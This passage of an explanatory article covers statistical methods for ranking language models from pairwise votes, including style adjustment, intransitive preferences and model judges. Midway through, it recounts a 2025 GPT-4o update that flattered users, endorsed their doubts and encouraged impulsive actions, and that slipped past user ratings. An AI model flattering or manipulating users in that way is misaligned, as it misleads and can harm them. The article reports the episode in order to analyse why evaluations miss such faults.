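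Frick and colleagues also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. It mostly sent mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to a Gemini model. In January 2025 they entered four versions of the router on Arena as if each were a single model. The best version scored 1,389, and its 25-point lead over the strongest model it could choose from corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. When each system was scored on its own weakest category, the router led by 51 points.

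The 25 points give a rough measure of what users lose when one model answers everything. The true gain was probably smaller, because 25 is the result for the best of four versions, which shared 8,616 votes. If all four were equally good, luck alone would lift the highest score by about 8 points. But a router with better predictions could gain more.

A separate leaderboard for each type of prompt is a simpler solution, but many types would have too few votes for precise scores. If a type makes up a share s of the votes, its confidence intervals are about 1/√s times as wide as the overall ones. Arena classes 5.5% of prompts as expert-level, so an overall interval of ±5 points becomes about ±21 on those prompts. Dividing the votes among Jung and colleagues' 400 topics would leave each model with an average of 13 votes per topic and an interval of roughly ±190 points.

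Requests for SQL, a language for querying databases, are only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would require 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. Their method needs only 100 to 250 prompts, with no votes on them, to come close to the ranking for a whole category, because it has already learned from votes on similar prompts. They showed this for Chinese and mathematics, two large categories, and predictions for rarer subjects would depend more on guesswork.

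*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) treats each model's score as a linear function of a prompt feature, such as length, and computes a range of plausible ranks for each model. In an example with five models, the estimated order changed as prompts grew longer. But the ranges also widened, and beyond a certain length the data no longer supported any order among several of the models. Splitting votes by prompt type therefore avoids relying on an average that may not apply to a given type, but the resulting estimates may be too imprecise to use.

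### Adjusting for length and formatting

Besides the prompt, the style of an answer affects votes. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so a model can gain votes without giving better information. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena separates the two. They add four features to the Bradley–Terry fit: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each feature enters as a relative difference, which for length is based on

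(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matters a great deal when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but hardly at all when they are 500 and 520. The fit estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and attributes the rest to the model. Suppose A leads B by 35 Elo points, a 55% win rate, and its longer answers account for 30 of those points. The adjusted lead is 5 points, a win rate of about 51%.

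When Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the adjustment to include emojis and emotional tone.

The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that rates models the same way. A 100-point lead in this ranking means a model should win 64% of votes when the two answers do not differ in style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar adjustment for a judge model and describes it as answering the counterfactual question of which answer people would prefer if both had the same length.

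The adjusted win rate suits a company that plans to instruct its model to write briefly. A company that will offer the model unchanged should look at the unadjusted win rate, because its users will see the long answers. The adjustment can also remove too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed votes and did not vary style in an experiment. An answer that explains its reasoning is often both longer and better, and the fit may attribute some of the improvement to length.

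A single length effect is an average across voters. If half the voters prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones just as strongly, the estimated effect is close to zero and the adjustment does almost nothing, even though length decides many votes. This is a practical concern because Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were the most common source of divergence between annotators. The effect also varies with the task. In August 2025, about three weeks after opening a leaderboard for models that search the web, Arena made unadjusted scores the default there because it had noticed that style affected those votes differently.

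### One score for groups that disagree

When groups of voters or prompts differ, fitting one score to all of them amounts to using a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry scores rank options by Borda count, which they define as an option's average chance of winning against the others. The result assumes unlimited votes and equal sampling of every pair. Arena approximates equal sampling by giving rare pairings more weight.

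The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average win rate equal to its actual average win rate. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the options in the order of their actual averages.

Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The same split could occur between two types of prompt instead of two groups of voters.

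| Contest | Actual result | Result that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| A against C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

A has an average win rate of 60%, B 70% and C 20%, so B leads A by 53 Elo points. But a majority of voters prefer A to B, and a majority prefer A to C. B leads because every voter ranks it above C, while 40% rank C above A. Without C, A would lead B by 60% to 40%. Other mixtures of groups have no such overall favourite, because the majority preferences form a cycle.

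The ranking also depends on how often the site compares each pair. If it compared A with B more than twice as often as it compared either with C, and did not correct for this, A would come first. More votes can't settle which order is right, because that depends on what the ranking is for. B is the better choice for someone who wants the highest average win rate against the other models, and A for someone who wants the model that most people would pick over any rival.

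Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on US college admissions and may mention the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 each, while the other 20% need it and gain 20 each. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 per user on average but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

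The two measures agree under some conditions, such as when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option, but they don't agree in general. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes on every pair, because knowing that someone prefers A to B doesn't reveal how much they prefer it.

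They also tested what happens when one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the data they used, half the votes were about which answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful. They trained reward models on these votes and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both.

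Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores and judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The votes contained information about the conflict between the two aims that was lost when they were averaged into a single score.

### Rare and serious failures

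A vote for the better of two answers counts the same whether the losing answer was slightly dull or recommended a dangerous drug dose. Rare faults therefore barely affect a win rate, even when they are serious. Suppose an update to a model introduces a fault on 1% of prompts, and raters always notice it and vote against it. If the model would otherwise have won half of those prompts, its win rate falls by half a percentage point. If it would have won all of them, the win rate falls by one point, which is the largest drop possible.

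Suppose a new version has a fault that makes it lose every comparison on 1% of prompts, but is otherwise equal to the old version. The old version will then win 50.5% of all comparisons. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 105,000 votes, or about 420,000 if raters notice the fault only half the time. A small improvement elsewhere can hide the fault completely, because if the new version wins 52% of votes on the other 99% of prompts, it wins 51.5% overall.

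Looking for the fault directly takes far fewer answers than detecting it through a win rate. A random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that occurs on 1% of prompts. But someone has to know what to look for, and they can't learn that from a win rate.

Faults that voters like are even harder to detect by voting. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests before the release generally looked good. The company had also tried the update on a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and use of the product suggested that they liked it.

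Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. It later called the decision wrong and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

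OpenAI did not publish the win rates from these tests, so the size of the users' preference is unknown. A larger test would probably not have exposed the fault, because the answers were too agreeable and people were voting for agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the training had also rewarded agreeable answers. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and the company believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

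## When preferences run in circles

Preferences are intransitive when they form a circle, such as when a majority prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. A leaderboard can't show a circle, because any ranking of the three models contradicts at least one of these majority preferences.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity is a mild condition that rules circles out. If A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half of its comparisons with C, then A must win at least half of its comparisons with C. These win rates violate it, because C beats A:

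| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| B | 30% | – | 60% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 40% | – | 47.5% |

Strong stochastic transitivity also sets a minimum for A's win rate against C. It must be at least as high as A's win rate against B and B's against C. The win rates below meet the weak condition but not the strong one, because A beats C only 60% of the time while B beats C 65% of the time:

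| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
| B | 45% | – | 65% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 35% | – | 37.5% |

The Bradley–Terry model is even stricter. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time.

### What a single score does with a circle

In the Bradley–Terry model, one competitor beats another more than half the time only if its score is higher. The model therefore can't represent a circle of preferences, which would require A's score to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) raises this objection to training language models on preferences with Bradley–Terry scores.

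The fitting software returns scores anyway. If each pair in the circular table has the same number of votes, the scores rank the models by average win rate, in the order A, C, B. A finishes about 46 Elo points above C, although C beats A 55% of the time, and C finishes about 12 points above B, although B beats C 60% of the time. If each model instead beat the next one in the circle by the same margin, all three would get the same score.

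Two numbers per model are enough to represent such a circle. Give each model a pair (u, v) and set

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A v_B − v_A u_B))

When every v is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with u as the score. But if (u, v) is (0.89, 0) for A, (−0.45, 0.77) for B and (−0.45, −0.77) for C, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two-thirds of the time.

### How consistent raters produce a circle

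A circle doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can form one even if every voter has a clear ranking. Suppose three equally large groups rank the models as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each model beats the next with two-thirds of the votes. The groups don't have to be equal, but the circle only occurs if each has less than half the voters.

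Random rater error makes this circle harder to detect. If raters reverse one vote in five, each win rate falls from 66.7% to 60%, and the votes needed for 90% power on each pair rise from about 95 to 263. With 263 votes per pair, the chance that all three results are significant is still only about 73%. Raters outside the three groups can also hide the circle. If the three groups make up 30% of raters and everyone else splits evenly on each pair, the win rates fall to 55% without any rater error.

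Differences between prompt types can have the same effect as differences between groups. For example, everyone might agree on the order A, B, C for coding; B, C, A for creative writing; and C, A, B for translation. The overall win rates then form the same circle as long as each type makes up less than half of the prompts.

Criteria can also run in circles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between pairs of models, and found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The search covered every combination of three from six measures, so finding at least one circle per subject was fairly easy. The result also concerns a researcher's choice of measures rather than anyone's preferences.

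*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates how often circles arise if raters rank answers at random. With three raters and three answers, the chance of a circle is 1 in 18. With n answers, the chance of no circle is at most (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down, so 30 answers have at least about a 44% chance of containing a circle. Real raters agree that some answers are better than others, which makes circles rarer.

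### False circles in small samples

Chance alone can also produce circles. If three models are equal, the observed winner of each pair is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners are circles, so a false circle appears a quarter of the time. Among 15 equal models, about 114 of the 455 trios would look circular.

When the models differ, more votes make a false circle less likely. Suppose model A beats model B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and A beats C 52% of the time. With 100 votes per pair, the observed majorities form a circle 23% of the time, but with 10,000 they do so less than 0.1% of the time.

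*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that when every option is compared with every other, any circle of four or more options includes three that form a circle themselves. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith therefore proposed counting these circular trios to measure how far the results are from a single ranking. The count doesn't reflect the size of each win, so a 51% win counts the same as a 90% win.

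### Testing for real circles

Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small study can fail to find a circle because it has few votes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that weak transitivity does not hold. Rejecting it provides positive evidence that the majorities fit a ranking.

The test measures how strongly the votes contradict every possible circle. For an observed win rate x from n votes, the evidence against an even split is

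2n × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

which is close to 4n(x − ½)² when x is near 50%. Suppose each pair has 500 votes, A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 54%. These results could hide a circle in two ways:

- C might really beat A. The evidence against this is 4 × 500 × 0.04² = 3.2.
- B might really beat A, and C might really beat B. The evidence against this is 2 × 4 × 500 × 0.02² = 1.6.

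The test statistic is the smaller number, 1.6. With more than three models, it is the smallest result across all trios. The statistic must exceed 4.23 to establish transitivity at the 5% level, so these votes don't establish it, though the same win rates would with about 1,320 votes per pair.

Toyoda applied the test only to simulated votes, with 3 to 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. In the hardest case, the test wrongly indicated transitivity about 5% of the time, as intended. When three items formed a circle with win rates of 60%, as in the example of three groups with 20% rater error, the test produced no errors in 2,000 runs at each sample size. The method requires the same number of votes on every pair, so it can't yet handle Arena's data, in which some pairs have thousands of votes and others none. A few nearly equal models would also prevent a positive result, because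 the outcome depends on the least certain trio.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test the usual null hypothesis that one score per item explains the results. They fit the scores by least squares and add up the squared gaps between predicted and actual results, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. A sum too large to be explained by chance is evidence against one score per item. They designed the method for margins of victory and found lasting departures from one score per team in the NBA.

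This test can't detect circular preferences unless the comparisons form a closed loop. If a study compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, some set of scores always fits the results perfectly. The same is true if a study compares every model only with one fixed baseline.

Results can depart significantly from a single score without forming a circle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits a table of results into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part left over. Singh and Davidov point out in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) that a table can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. For example, the win rates of 55%, 65% and 60% above don't fit a single score, but A beats both rivals and B beats C.

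### Evidence from human votes

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured the cyclic part of the same 57,477 Arena votes that Huang and colleagues studied. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The paper then simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model to estimate how large the cyclic part would be by chance. The cyclic part of the real votes was significantly larger, and it remained so when the minimum was 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008).

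According to the paper, pooling different prompts and voters could explain the excess. Careless voting could too, because reversed votes compress large gaps more than small ones, which creates a cyclic part even when the underlying preferences don't run in circles.

In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) tested whether one score per model could fit Arena votes on the most frequently compared models. They repeatedly split the votes at random, fitted scores to one half and checked them on the other. The share of splits showing a significant misfit rose from about 10% with only a few models to about 60% with 21. Their test kept the two answer positions separate, so voters' preference for one side of the screen would also count as misfit.

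Other analyses suggest that any circles have little effect on the ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined an Arena data set in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model, so first place was not part of a circle, though the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena votes between related models, such as two versions from one family, depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern. Correcting for this moved scores by an average of 2.2 Elo points and left the order almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.9999). About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, which limits the effect of the correction. The corrected fit still gives each model a single score, so this result doesn't rule out circles.

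*Inclusion Arena* (2025), which describes a rival to Chatbot Arena that collects votes inside consumer apps, fitted two numbers per model to data from both platforms. One of these numbers, v, was close to 1 for models on its own platform, the value the Bradley–Terry model requires, and more spread out for models on Chatbot Arena. The paper concludes that its votes are more transitive because they come from real use. But it compared the plots by eye and reported no significance test. One app also supplied 98% of its votes, so less varied prompts may explain the difference instead.

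None of these analyses establishes that three particular language models form a circle among human voters. A study would need to find that all three win rates were significantly above 50%. If each were 52%, the study would need about 6,570 votes per pair for 90% power on each, while an average pair on Arena has about 100. Pooled votes also don't show whether individuals have circular preferences, because testing that requires the same person to compare all three answers to the same prompt.

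### Evidence from judge models

Judge models can make all these comparisons cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from 20 models to prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores models by their win rate against a fixed baseline. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

On individual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive 4% of the time when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% of the time when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive 21–23% of the time in both cases, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The order of the answers affected at least one of its three choices on over 96% of prompts.

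Averaging removed most of these circles. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments when they included both answer orders, and only rare ones when they assigned the order at random. The win rates still didn't exactly fit a single score for each model. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. With single scores, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

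### Evidence from models' own choices

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines what language models choose for themselves. Seven models repeatedly chose between items from four sets of 50: jokes, people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. In one circle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

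The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity and compared this with the shortfall in simulated choices based on a single score per item. In nearly all cases, the shortfall was too large to be explained by chance. It remained significant when they kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of several rankings, in which each choice came from one ranking picked at random. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. This supports Condorcet's explanation, in which consistent rankings combine into inconsistent overall preferences. But correlated errors could produce a similar pattern, and the researchers had no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist.

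Some circular preferences reflected poor knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Human choices in the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture of three rankings, weighted 59%, 26% and 15%, but people were choosing whom to sacrifice, not voting on chatbot answers.

### How the baseline can decide the order

Many benchmarks reduce the number of comparisons by testing every model against one fixed baseline. Strong transitivity guarantees that this puts any two models in the right order, because if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every third model. Without strong transitivity, the baseline can reverse the order. In the table where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, using C as the baseline puts B ahead of A.

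With Condorcet's three groups, the reversal is larger. If C is the baseline, B scores 67% and A scores 33%. If B is the baseline, A scores 67% and B scores 50%, because it is tied with itself. Collecting more votes reduces the statistical uncertainty in each ranking, but the two rankings still conflict.

Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models repeatedly, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under every baseline, and any given pair of baselines gave the same rank to 61% of the models on average. Some of these changes in rank could come from sampling error between nearly equal models, so they don't measure intransitivity alone.

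### Alternatives to a single baseline or score

The table below compares the number of votes needed for 20 models. It assumes about 1,000 votes per estimate, enough for a 95% interval of 3 points either way.

| Method | What it must estimate | Approximate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 19 win rates | 19,000 |
| Round-robin average | 20 average win rates | 10,000 |
| Two numbers per model | 37 free parameters | 20,000 |
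| Full table of match-ups | 190 win rates | 190,000 |
| Game-theoretic ranking | 190 win rates | 190,000 |

A full table of win rates shows the result for every pair of models, but the number of votes it needs grows with the square of the number of models. For the 427 models on Arena's leaderboard, 1,000 votes per pair would take about 91 million votes, ten times as many as Arena has collected. Readers would also have to decide for themselves which model is best.

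A round-robin average (the Borda count) needs fewer votes because each vote counts toward two models' averages. Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed baseline with a round robin and Bradley–Terry scores, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose a tournament that places a new model by matching it with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes 5 match-ups instead of 19 or 20.

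The average win rate depends on which opponents are included. In Condorcet's example, A, B and C all average 50%. If a company enters an identical copy of C, B gains another opponent that it usually beats and A gains another that it usually loses to. B's average rises to 56% and A's falls to 44%. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that redundant entries distort Elo ratings in this way.

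Giving each model several numbers can represent circles without measuring every pair separately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses this approach to predict preferences between answers, but its circular test data were artificial, created by switching criteria, for example judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) gives a related method that works when many pairs have few or no votes. Using two numbers per model nearly doubles the free parameters, from 19 to 37 for 20 models, so a fit needs roughly twice as many votes for the same average precision. The fit predicts which model would win each match-up but does not rank the models.

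Game-theoretic methods produce a ranking even when preferences run in circles. They set up a game in which two players each pick a model and the win rate is the payoff. The solution is a mixture of picks that no opponent can beat on average. In Condorcet's example, the mixture gives each model a weight of one-third. Adding a copy of C would split C's third between C and the copy and leave the weights of A and B unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection against copies to games with more players and computes its ratings with linear programming, a standard optimization method.

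When there are no circles, simpler methods may give the same ranking as more complex ones. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played the social deduction game Werewolf, and voting methods, Elo ratings and a game-theoretic ranking all put them in the same order.

The mixture can be very sensitive to close results. If one model beats every rival, even by 51% to 49%, it receives all the weight. Distinguishing a 51% to 49% win from the reverse result takes about 26,000 votes on that pair of models.

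## Whether model judges escape the limit

With a judge model, the 26,000 votes needed to detect a 51% win rate would cost between $6.50 and $108. This estimate uses prices from *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source program for running such judges and lists seven current ones at $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using model judges because human votes were slow and expensive to collect. A judge also gives nearly the same verdicts when someone repeats the study.

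More votes from a model judge reduce sampling error but not the judge's systematic preferences, such as favoring long answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Kargi and Salinas note that changing the judge lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and its rank from second to eighth. The published error margins were only 2.0 and 2.5 points.

### Variance and bias

An estimate can miss the true value because it varies from sample to sample or because its long-run average is wrong. The average squared error is the sum of the two parts:

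mean squared error = variance + bias²

If the aim is to learn what people prefer, human votes from a random sample of the rater pool have no bias. Five hundred of them give a standard error of 2.2 points, and 50,000 judge votes give 0.22. Suppose the judge exaggerates every margin by 40%. The table compares the typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error), in percentage points:

| True margin | Judge's bias | Error of 50,000 judge votes | Error of 500 human votes |
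|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The judge gives a better estimate than the human votes for margins below about 5.6 points and a worse one for larger margins. In general, the estimate from a judge with a bias of b is no more accurate than one from 1/(4b²) human votes, however many judgments the judge makes. That is 2,500 votes for a bias of 1 point and 625 for a bias of 2 points.

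A judge that exaggerates margins still picks the right winner, but a constant bias towards one model can make it pick the wrong one when the gap is small. Suppose the judge understates model A's margin by 1.5 points in every study. If A's true margin is 3 points, the judge almost always picks A, while 500 human votes do so 91% of the time. If A's true margin is 1 point, the human votes are right 67% of the time and the judge only 1%. In that case, the judge's 95% confidence interval, about 0.4 points either way, would usually exclude a tie and favour the wrong model.

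### Automatic metrics against crowdworkers

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) measured this trade-off in machine translation. It compared human ratings with automatic metrics on 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BERTScore, which measures how closely a translation resembles a reference translation, ranked the two systems differently from the human evaluation in 10.2% of pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 of those 10.2 percentage points, so more test sentences would hardly have helped.

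The human evaluation used over a thousand ratings per system. With fewer ratings, its random error grew, and at about 600 per system it was no more accurate than BERTScore. Even raters with no random error would have needed about 300 ratings per system to match BERTScore, because each system's translations vary in quality from sentence to sentence.

Wei and Jia found that metrics were more accurate than human ratings when there were few ratings or when two systems were close in quality. For very close systems, a small human study is little better than a coin toss, so a metric can do better by being right somewhat more often than wrong. BERTScore also showed significant differences in over half of the pairs where the human evaluation showed none. Significance alone doesn't show that BERTScore was right, since a biased metric with little random error can significantly favor the worse system.

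The advantage depends on the task. On summaries, the best metrics disagreed with the human evaluation on about 30% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias. The analysis also assumes that crowdworkers are unbiased, but they too are biased when judged against professional translators.

### Judge scores and Arena scores

Current model judges rank models well but can misestimate how far apart they are in quality. Kargi and Salinas had eight judges each evaluate about 25,000 Arena comparisons, covering 55 models, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts. The rank correlation with scores from human votes was between 0.87 and 0.98, but the average error was 45.9 Elo points. The judges rated weak models too low and strong models too high.

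A model judge can produce a larger Elo gap than human voters do if it is more consistent than they are. Suppose model A's answers are slightly better than model B's on most prompts. People might choose A 60% of the time, while a judge that notices the difference more reliably chooses A 80% of the time. Both correctly favor A, but the human votes put it 70 Elo points ahead and the judge's votes put it 241 points ahead.

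Kargi and Salinas corrected this by using the size of the judge's preference. If s is the difference between the scores the judge gives two answers, they replace a full win with

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−βs)

and choose β to match human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a one-point difference counts as 62% of a win and a four-point difference as 88%. This reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points and hardly changed the order of the models. About 240 near-even human votes on a model would give the same average error.

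Lushtaku and colleagues found a larger error when they compared judge scores with human scores for 20 models. Their default judge was off by 54 Elo points on average, or about 8 points of win rate between closely matched models. Kargi and Salinas found average errors of 17 to 31 Elo points on the same collection of Arena votes. Much of the difference is probably because Lushtaku and colleagues used only 2,000 comparisons and a preset β of 0.3, while Kargi and Salinas used more comparisons and a fitted β.

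Ordinary confidence intervals miss this kind of error, because resampling a judge's votes reproduces its bias every time. Kargi and Salinas instead used conformal prediction, which bases the interval on past errors. For each model with both a judge score and a human score, they divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of the judge score. They then found the ratio that about 90% of the models did not exceed. The interval for a new model extends that many standard errors on either side of its judge score.

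These 90% intervals had median widths of 132 to 261 Elo points with plain wins and losses, and 74 to 143 with calibrated probabilities. Even the smallest median is more than twice the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

The method assumes that new models and prompts resemble the old ones. When the researchers reused the ratio from one set of Arena votes on a newer set, the intervals covered the human score 71% of the time instead of 90%. On ComparIA, a French-language arena, coverage was 82%. Re-estimating the ratio from each new collection raised coverage to about 94%, but required human votes from that collection. Two of the judges also ranked models much less accurately on ComparIA, and one of them reversed its choice in 46.8% of comparisons when the answers switched order.

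### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Model judges sometimes match individual human votes more often than another person does. GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's experts about 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This doesn't mean GPT-4 had better judgment than the experts.

Suppose every item divides people 70 to 30. Two people agree 58% of the time, but the noise ceiling is 70%, so a judge can make mistakes and still beat 58%. For example, a judge that picks the less popular answer on one item in five agrees with individual votes 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%).

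Those mistakes can distort a win rate by a lot. Suppose the majority favours model A on half the items and model B on the other half, so A's human win rate is 50%. If the judge is wrong on 20% of the items, always in A's favour, it picks A on 70% of all items. A human rater makes more mistakes, since 30% of votes go against the majority. But the votes of many people average to the correct 50%, while running the same judge many times doesn't correct its 70%.

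Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge which matches the true verdict on a share r of items can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. A judge with 85% agreement could therefore reverse the order of two models up to 30 points apart. That is the worst case, but they also found a badly disturbed ranking in a realistic test, where they graded the ten best models on MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. When a better model correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong, the judge marks the answer as wrong.

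Lushtaku and colleagues compared seven current model judges with Arena voters and found that Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa with the voters was 0.2. They say the judges outperformed this figure, but none did. With 200 comparisons, the human figure has a standard error of at least 0.05, so the best judges and the researchers could be equally good at matching the voters.

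### Combining many judge votes with a few human votes

Researchers can estimate a judge's bias by collecting human votes on a random sample of the same items. Suppose a judge gives model A a win rate of 58% on 50,000 items. People also vote on a random sample of 500 of those items, where A wins 57% of the judge's votes and 53% of the human votes. The judge appears to overstate A's win rate by 4 points, so the corrected win rate is 54%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and it is closely related to an older method, control variates.

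Subtracting the full difference can add error if the judge is poor, so the usual version gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

Here H is the human win rate on the sample, J_sample is the judge's win rate on the same items, and J_all is its win rate on the full set. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. If the full set is very large, J_all has almost no sampling error and the variance with n human votes is

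(σ_h² − 2λρσ_hσ_j + λ²σ_j²) / n

where σ_h and σ_j are the standard deviations of single human and judge votes, and ρ is their correlation. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_h/σ_j, which gives

σ_h²(1 − ρ²) / n

The judge therefore reduces the number of human votes needed by a fraction ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no votes on randomly chosen items, no other unbiased method reduces it further unless it uses more information about the prompts.

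When win rates are near 50% and there are no ties, ρ is twice the agreement rate between judge and human, minus one. Kargi and Salinas found 71.9–77.5% agreement on decisive comparisons. At that rate, a judge would reduce the number of human votes needed by 19–30%, so 500 human votes with the judge would be as informative as about 620 to 720 human votes alone. The reduction would probably be smaller for two closely matched models, because it is harder to choose between their responses.

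Human disagreement limits ρ because a judge can't predict which person will vote. Its best possible output for each item is pᵢ, the share of people who prefer A. The squared correlation between pᵢ and a single vote, ρ², is then the variance of pᵢ divided by the variance of the vote. At an overall win rate of 50%, ρ² equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two people agree.

| Agreement between two people | Largest possible saving | Most that 500 human votes can be worth |
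|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 556 |
| 60% | 20% | 625 |
| 66% | 32% | 735 |
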